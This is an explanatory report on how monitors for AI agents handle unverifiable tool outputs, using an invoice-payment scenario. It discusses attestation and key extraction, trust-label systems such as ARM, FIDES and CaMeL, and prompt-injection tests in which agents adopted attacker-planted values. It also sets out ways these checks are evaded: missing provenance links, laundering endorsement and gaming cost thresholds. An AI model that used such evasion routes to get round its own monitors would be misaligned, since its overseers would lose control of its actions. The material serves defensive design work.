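Fixing the four forgeries hardly improved the test coverage. It went from 37 of 112 refusals to 39 of 119, and the engineer had only just added the two newly covered refusals. Writing tests for the refusals themselves raised coverage to 112 of 119, and later to all 146 that the program had by then. The engineer still found another false pass later, which depended on a check that looked in the wrong place.

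This is one program, and Hill made nearly all the measurements himself. He also reports that his measuring tools gave a passing result seven times when they had measured nothing. But the problem occurs in other software too. He cites a 2022 vulnerability in cosign, a tool that checks signed statements about software. When a user asked it to check for one type of statement, it could report success even if the software had no statement of that type, as long as it had a valid one of another type.

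A company that relies on receipts should therefore test its monitor with bad ones. For the invoice, the tests could include a receipt with a wrong signature, a genuine receipt from another payment, a receipt with no amount, and a missing receipt. The monitor should reject every case, and the company should repeat the tests whenever the checking code changes.

### What attestation would add

The company could use attestation to check which code a vendor's server loaded. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, explain how this works on a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor's security hardware measures the software before the operating system starts, and it signs the result. The signed report also has a field that software inside the virtual machine can fill. A payment vendor could put a fingerprint of the server's connection key there, so that the monitor can check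 that it is connected to the measured machine.

The measurement is only useful if someone knows which source code it corresponds to. Kettle, made by the authors' own company, builds software inside a protected machine and records the source version, libraries and tools it used. It includes a hash of that record in the signed report. A customer can then check that a program came from particular source code without rebuilding it.

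If the vendor did all this and let an independent reviewer read the scanner's source code, the reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the line that skips large files. If the vendor added that line after the review, the measurement would change, and the monitor could refuse to use the server. Of the mechanisms in this section, only attestation could directly reveal a secret change to the code on a vendor's own machine.

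Attestation would not show that the directory's code is correct. Arko and Asad write that attestation proves where software came from and how someone built it, "not software intent". It also would not reveal that the approved code is reading a false account number from its database. The launch measurement doesn't cover data that the tool loads later, and it may stay the same if an attacker breaks into the running program.

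To detect such a break-in, the system has to measure itself while it runs, and the results may pass through several components before they reach the verifier. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2023) analyses which of those components could alter the results. In one of its scenarios, a virus checker examines a system, and a more protected program examines the virus checker. The verifier is given the expected structure of the evidence in advance, so it would detect a missing part. But an attacker could change the measured value inside a part, just as a compromised scanner can return "clean" for an infected file. The paper gives a procedure for rewriting an attestation so that as few components as possible can tamper with the evidence. Okafor and colleagues' argument applies here too, since evidence about a component is reliable only if that component can't change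 it.

The hardware is a further weakness. Arko and Asad exclude physical attacks, such as putting a device between the processor and its memory, but the vendor of an upstream tool may own the machine and so have the access these attacks require. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack of this kind that recovered secret attestation keys from Intel servers with up-to-date software. Someone with such a key can sign a report for code that isn't running. A vendor that rents its servers from a large cloud company would probably need that company's help to carry out such an attack.

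*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers the same problem for governments that want to oversee how companies use AI models. Ansari lists subverted attestation among the ways the organisation running a model could cheat. He rates 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms and finds none adequate against a state-level organisation with strong technical abilities. A payment vendor is a much weaker opponent, but it too has the advantage of running the system that the evidence describes.

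### Who signs, and what can still be false

| Mechanism | Who signs | What it proves | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code signature | The publisher, or someone using its account or key | This key signed exactly this release | The tool's described behaviour, if the release contains hidden code |
| Pinned definition | Nobody; the client stores a hash | The description and schemas match the approved ones | The description itself, if the code behind it has changed |
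| Runtime receipt | The agent's runtime or a separate proxy | This request went out and this reply came back | The reply, such as a false "sent" |
| Service receipt | The service that received the call | The service gave this account of the call | The service's account, or an owner's belief that no other calls took place |
| Web-session proof | The website authenticates the connection; the monitor or a notary helps to hold the keys | A named site sent the revealed text | The text itself, or the impression it gives without the hidden parts |
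| Public log | The log's operator and its witnesses | The log contains this entry, and clients see the same log if enough witnesses are honest | A record that is false for everyone, or a search result that leaves entries out |
| Attestation | The processor, with a key that its manufacturer vouches for | The machine loaded this code | The code's results, the data it uses, or the whole report if someone has extracted the key |

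## What should a monitor do with a claim it cannot verify?

Suppose the company gets its first invoice from a new supplier, again for €8,400. There is no payment history, only one directory lists the supplier, and nobody answers the supplier's phone. The monitor can't tell whether the account number is right, but it can identify where the number came from. A trust label attached to the data records that source and how far the company trusts it, and limits what an agent may use the data for.

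### Five levels of trust

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes a monitor built on such labels, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). It sits between the agent and the tool servers and gives every piece of data one of five levels. From least to most trusted, they are:

1. tool descriptions, which a hostile server can write as it likes
2. output from untrusted tools, such as text from the open web
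3. output from trusted tools, such as a signed reply from a known service
4. the user's messages
5. the operator's instructions to the agent

Data with several sources takes the lowest level among them. To apply this rule, ARM keeps a graph that links each tool call to its inputs and outputs. When the agent proposes a sensitive call, such as a payment, ARM follows the links backwards to find the lowest level in the call's history. By default, it refuses the call if that level is below "trusted tool".

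Fields in a single reply can also have different labels. In Chinaei's example, a contact record has a trusted name and an untrusted email address, because an outsider supplied the address. ARM blocks emails to that address, though the agent could still use the name.

The company could label the directory's replies in the same way. Its engineers generally trust the directory but know the vendor accepts changes to bank details by telephone, so they mark the account number as untrusted. The agent looks up the supplier, passes the number through a tool that removes the spaces, and proposes a payment for an amount that an employee typed herself.

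| Part of the payment call | Where it came from | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The employee's request | User's message |
| Payee's name | The directory | Trusted tool |
| Account number | The directory, then the tool that removes spaces | Untrusted tool |
| The whole call | The lowest of the above | Untrusted tool |

ARM refuses the payment. Removing the spaces from the number made no difference, because its history still includes the untrusted original. If the agent had read the amount from the invoice, ARM would have refused for that reason alone, since an outsider wrote the invoice.

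This works only if the graph is complete. A call with no recorded data behind it gets the highest trust level, so a missing link raises trust when it should lower it. Chinaei tested ARM on three attacks he built by hand, each aimed at one feature of the graph. ARM stopped all three, and a simpler monitor that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session stopped none. The tests don't show how often ARM would refuse legitimate calls.

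### Who assigns the first label

Chinaei acknowledges that the scheme is only as reliable as the labels people assign when data enters. If the engineers had marked the account number as trusted, the lowest trust level in the payment call would have been "trusted tool", and ARM would have allowed the payment to the fraudster. With the number marked as untrusted, ARM also refuses to pay suppliers whose details are correct, because the label applies to the whole directory and doesn't show whether a particular account number is right.

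The same choice arises in FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES uses two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and separate labels for confidentiality. A small program around each tool attaches the labels to a whole reply or to single fields as the tool reads data. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body. A payment policy could likewise require a trusted account number but allow an untrusted reference line. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, whereas ARM gives them the lowest level of trust.

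Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, but they had to add the labels themselves. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. With these labels and the policy checks on, no attack succeeded, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged. A company can't label its data this way because it doesn't have a list of future attacks.

The checks also blocked legitimate work. On banking tasks with the model GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% without policy checks and 37.5% with them. FIDES completed 52.5% with checks, partly because it keeps untrusted data from the planning model until the model needs it. The checks were meant to block many of the remaining tasks, which told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. An accounts agent does something close to this when it processes an invoice.

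Microsoft released a version of FIDES for developers in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers write the labels into each tool's code, and the system treats a tool without labels as trusted and public, whereas MCP's defaults are cautious when a developer leaves out annotations. Microsoft describes the release as experimental and has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. Afsar's random sample of MCP servers suggests that developers often leave out optional safety information.

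CaMeL, another system of this kind, records more about each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL attaches a list of sources and a list of permitted readers to the output of every call. Values from the user are trusted. A tool's values may be trusted, untrusted, or trusted only under conditions that somebody has to choose and the system checks while the agent runs. For example, a company might trust account numbers from the directory only if they are more than 30 days old, which would give a supplier time to notice a false one.

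*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) criticizes CaMeL and FIDES for checking where data came from but not whether it is correct. It proposes accepting a value from an untrusted source if enough independent sources confirm it. Sources count as independent only if an attacker would have to corrupt each one separately, so two directories that copy from one wholesaler would count once. This helps with established suppliers, but the new supplier appears in only one directory.

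### Raising a label after a check

If the supplier finally answers the phone and reads out the same account number, the company has good reason to trust the number. Someone then has to raise the number's trust label, which security researchers call endorsement. The labels no longer protect anything if the wrong component can do this.

A monitor should never raise a claim's trust label just because the claim has been processed. According to *SPA* (2026), a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted, even when an isolated language model with no access to tools wrote it. Otherwise an attacker could turn a false number into a trusted one by having a model repeat it.

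Untrusted data should not trigger endorsement either. Suppose the directory's reply includes a note that the vendor has verified the number, and the agent runs the endorsement step because of that note. Under the rules of *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and labels, the number would remain untrusted because untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse it.

People can raise a label by accident. ARM ranks the user's messages above everything that tools return. An employee who copies the account number from the directory's website into her request therefore raises its label by two levels, although nobody has checked the number.

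Costa and colleagues mention that a document's label could be raised after a classifier finds no hostile instructions in it, but they warn against relying too much on such classifiers. The classifier would not catch a false account number, which contains no instructions. Costa and colleagues also describe policies that accept untrusted data if it can carry very little information, such as a single yes or no. This makes it hard to smuggle in a command, but it does not protect against a scanner that falsely reports "clean" or "infected", since either answer fits in a single yes or no.

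Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, give a stricter rule, which they call robust endorsement. A component that has never seen the reported value works out what it should be, using only trusted sources. A fixed procedure then compares the two without using a language model. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't choose a value that passes. For an established supplier, the monitor could take the expected account number from the company's payment history and compare it with the one the directory returned. Asking a language model whether the directory's number looks right would break the rule, because text in the directory's reply could influence the model's answer.

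Seip and colleagues built this rule into an agent that operates a computer through its screen. They tested it on 78 tasks in which an attacker had planted a false value of the expected type, such as the address of a lookalike sender. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planning model, an unprotected agent adopted the attacker's value in 38.5% of the tasks and the protected agent in none. But the protected agent completed only 49.5% of 99 harmless web tasks, compared with 91.9% for the unprotected one. Many tasks depend on claims that nothing else can confirm. The researchers give the example of buying a laptop that meets some condition when only the seller's page shows whether it does.

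Their result also depends on which sources they chose to trust. They accept GitHub as a reference even though its users write much of its content, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. They exclude attacks on trusted sources, so a fraudster who altered the company's contact list would defeat the check.

Chinaei leaves endorsement as an open problem but suggests that permission to endorse should cover specific values or changes, with a record of each use. If the supplier confirms its account number by telephone, the company should raise the label on that number only. The call does not make the directory's other numbers more reliable, and if the supplier's number later changes, the new one should start as untrusted.

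### Responses short of refusal

Some claims will stay unverified, and a monitor that refuses all of them can reject true ones. The abstaining monitor in Gurram's test gave up correct answers, and ProbeID sometimes refused every candidate, including the genuine tool. ARM links each refusal to the agent's next call and refuses that call too, because the agent might learn something from the refusal and pass it on. An agent that couldn't pay the new supplier might then be unable to email a colleague for help.

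The monitor can instead let the task continue under conditions that limit the damage.

| Response | Example for the new supplier | If the account number is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | The agent can't add other payees or send email during this task | The thief may get this payment, but a hostile tool can't use the agent to start others |
| Delay | The company holds the payment for three days | The company loses nothing if someone finds the error in time, and the full €8,400 otherwise |
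| Staged action | The company pays €100 and waits for the supplier to confirm receipt | The thief gets €100 |
| Reversible action | An escrow service holds the money until the supplier confirms the account | The company gets the money back if it finds the error before release |
| Spending cap | A new payee can receive at most €1,000 a month | The thief gets up to €1,000 a month until someone notices |
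| Human approval | An employee decides | The thief gets €8,400 unless she has other evidence |

None of these measures makes the account number more likely to be right. A cap is the most dependable because it limits the loss without any further information, but it leaves an honest supplier waiting for most of its money. The company also needs a cap on total payments to new payees, or a thief could register ten of them and collect €10,000 a month.

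Delay and staging help only if new evidence can arrive through a channel the fraudster doesn't control. If he also changed the supplier's email address in the directory, he can confirm receipt of the €100 himself, and the company will send him the other €8,300. The confirmation has to come from a contact listed in the signed contract or from someone the company has met.

The best response also depends on the claim. If a scan reports an attachment as "clean", the company could open the file on a separate machine that can't reach the payment system. Waiting a day helps too, because security vendors may have added new malware to their lists by then, and a second scan could find it. If a tool reports an unconfirmed payment as "sent", the monitor can hold any retry until the bank statement arrives.

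The monitor can reduce permissions automatically. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations suggests that a client could treat a session as tainted once a tool has brought in untrusted data, and require more approvals from then on. It also describes a policy that blocks tools that contact outside systems once a session has read private data. These rules could limit the harm from instructions planted in a supplier's email. They would help less against a false account number, because the payment is the one action the agent must be able to take.

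### What a human approver can add

The company could send every payment with an untrusted account number to an employee for approval. If she sees only the directory's reply, she can't tell whether the number is correct any better than the monitor can. Her approval would also make the payment look more thoroughly checked than it was.

Repetition makes the problem worse. If one account number in 500 is false and she approves 20 payments a day, she will see a false number about every 25 working days. Costa et al. and Seip et al. both warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people start to approve requests without reading them.

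The approval screen in Microsoft's version of FIDES shows the tool and the label that blocked the call. The employee can see why the system stopped the payment, but the screen gives her no evidence about the number. Microsoft describes these approvals as coarse.

An approver is useful when she knows something the tool didn't supply. She may remember that the company never ordered the goods. The monitor can also show her evidence from elsewhere, such as the company's payment history or the date the directory's number changed.

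Her approval should also apply to only one exact payment. Shivakumar and colleagues built such approvals into Agenra, their proven monitor. The agent needs a new approval to change any argument or retry a failed call. The approval leaves the data's label unchanged, so it can't override the other rules. The monitor confirms that a reviewer approved the call, but it can't check the reviewer's judgment.

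People have limited attention, so the company should request human review only when a mistake would do serious harm. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports that Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions and a review whenever a tool's description, schema or permissions change.

### When a check is worth its cost

A telephone call to a supplier takes an employee's time, so the company has to decide which payments deserve one. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is false, $L$ the loss if the company acts on a false claim, $d$ the chance that the check detects the falsehood, and $c$ the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, the expected loss is $pL(1-d)$, plus the cost $c$. The check is therefore worth making when

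$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Suppose the company also pays suppliers in Britain, where 0.2% of the account numbers it receives are false. A call costs £5 and detects 90% of the false numbers. (These figures are invented.) For a £40,000 payment, the call saves an expected £72, so it is well worth making. For a £500 payment, it saves an expected £0.90, which is less than it costs. The call is worth making for payments above about £2,778.

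The rule assumes that the company checks before the money leaves and that a false alarm costs nothing. If the call wrongly raises doubts about 1% of correct numbers, and sorting out each case takes £20 of staff time, false alarms add about £0.20 to the average cost of a check. That hardly matters here, but false alarms would matter for a check that raised many of them or held up urgent payments.

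### A liar who chooses the payment

The weakest figure in the calculation is the 0.2%, which is an average over all payments. It may be a fair estimate for typing errors, which can affect any supplier, but a fraudster chooses which record to change and has no reason to choose at random.

Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a year and 20 go to false account numbers. If those 20 are spread evenly, each payment has a 0.2% chance of being false. But if fraudsters change records only among the 100 suppliers who each receive a single £40,000 payment, one in five of those payments is false. Telephoning before each one then saves an expected £7,200, rather than £72. The company would have called these suppliers anyway, so the mistaken estimate does no harm.

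It does do harm if the fraudsters know the rule. They could target payments of £2,700, just below the break-even point. The monitor calculates that a call would save £4.86, slightly less than it costs, so it skips the call. If all 20 false numbers are among 1,000 payments of this size, the true probability is 2% and each call would have saved £48.60. The company loses £54,000. Spending £5,000 on calls would have prevented about nine-tenths of that loss.

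The company can make the threshold harder to exploit by checking some smaller payments at random. Calling about one in five of those 1,000 payments would cost £1,000 and have a 98% chance of finding at least one false number. The company could then raise its estimate of how often numbers are false for payments of that size, and check the rest. It should also apply the rule to each payee's total, or a thief could split £40,000 into fifteen payments that each fall below the threshold.

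A directory's long record of correct replies doesn't settle the estimate either, since the directory can change.

### Audits and penalties

A company can also try to make lying unprofitable. Suppose a vendor can gain $g$ from a false reply, for example by keeping a payment that it reports as sent. The company audits a random share $a$ of calls, and each audit detects a lie with probability $d$, so the vendor's chance of being caught is $q = ad$. If it is caught, it returns the money and pays a penalty $P$. On average, a lie then earns the vendor

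$$(1-q)g - qP$$

This is negative, and lying doesn't pay, when

$$a \times d > \frac{g}{g+P}$$

With a gain of £1,000 and a penalty of £20,000, the right-hand side is 4.8%. If an audit detects 80% of lies, the company has to audit about 6% of calls. At that rate, the vendor loses an average of £8 on each lie, whereas at 5% it would gain an average of £160.

| Penalty | Share of calls to audit |
|---|---|
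| £250 | 100% |
| £1,000 | 63% |
| £5,000 | 21% |
| £20,000 | 6% |
| £100,000 | 1.2% |

A larger penalty allows fewer audits, but it makes mistaken findings more costly for honest vendors. If 1% of audits wrongly find a lie, an honest vendor would pay an average of £12 a call under the 6% scheme, which is probably more than it charges. The contract therefore needs a way to confirm a finding before anyone pays, and a way to tell a lie from a bug. Signed replies help with part of this, because the vendor can't deny what it reported.

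As with probes, the vendor must be unable to predict which calls the company will audit.

Audits work best against a known vendor that would have to lie often to gain much. Under the 6% scheme, a vendor that lies on 100 calls has a 99% chance of being caught at least once. The scanner vendor that skips large files to save on computing is in roughly this position, because each skipped file saves it very little.

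Penalties don't deter anonymous publishers because there is nobody to collect from. The developer of the fake Postmark package, for example, could publish another under a new name. If the penalty $P$ is zero, the vendor's chance of being caught would have to exceed 100% to deter cheating. The company could ask an unknown publisher for a deposit, but few people who give away tools would pay one. And if an intruder has taken over an honest vendor's server, the penalty falls on the vendor, not the intruder.

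A single large theft is also hard to deter. With the same £20,000 penalty, a vendor that can keep a £40,000 payment is deterred only if the company audits more than 83% of calls. That figure assumes the company gets its money back. If it doesn't, the thief risks £20,000 to gain £40,000, and he still profits even if the company is certain to catch him. The threat of losing future business means little to someone who plans to disappear after one payment. For a payment of that size, the company has to make the £5 telephone call before it sends the money.
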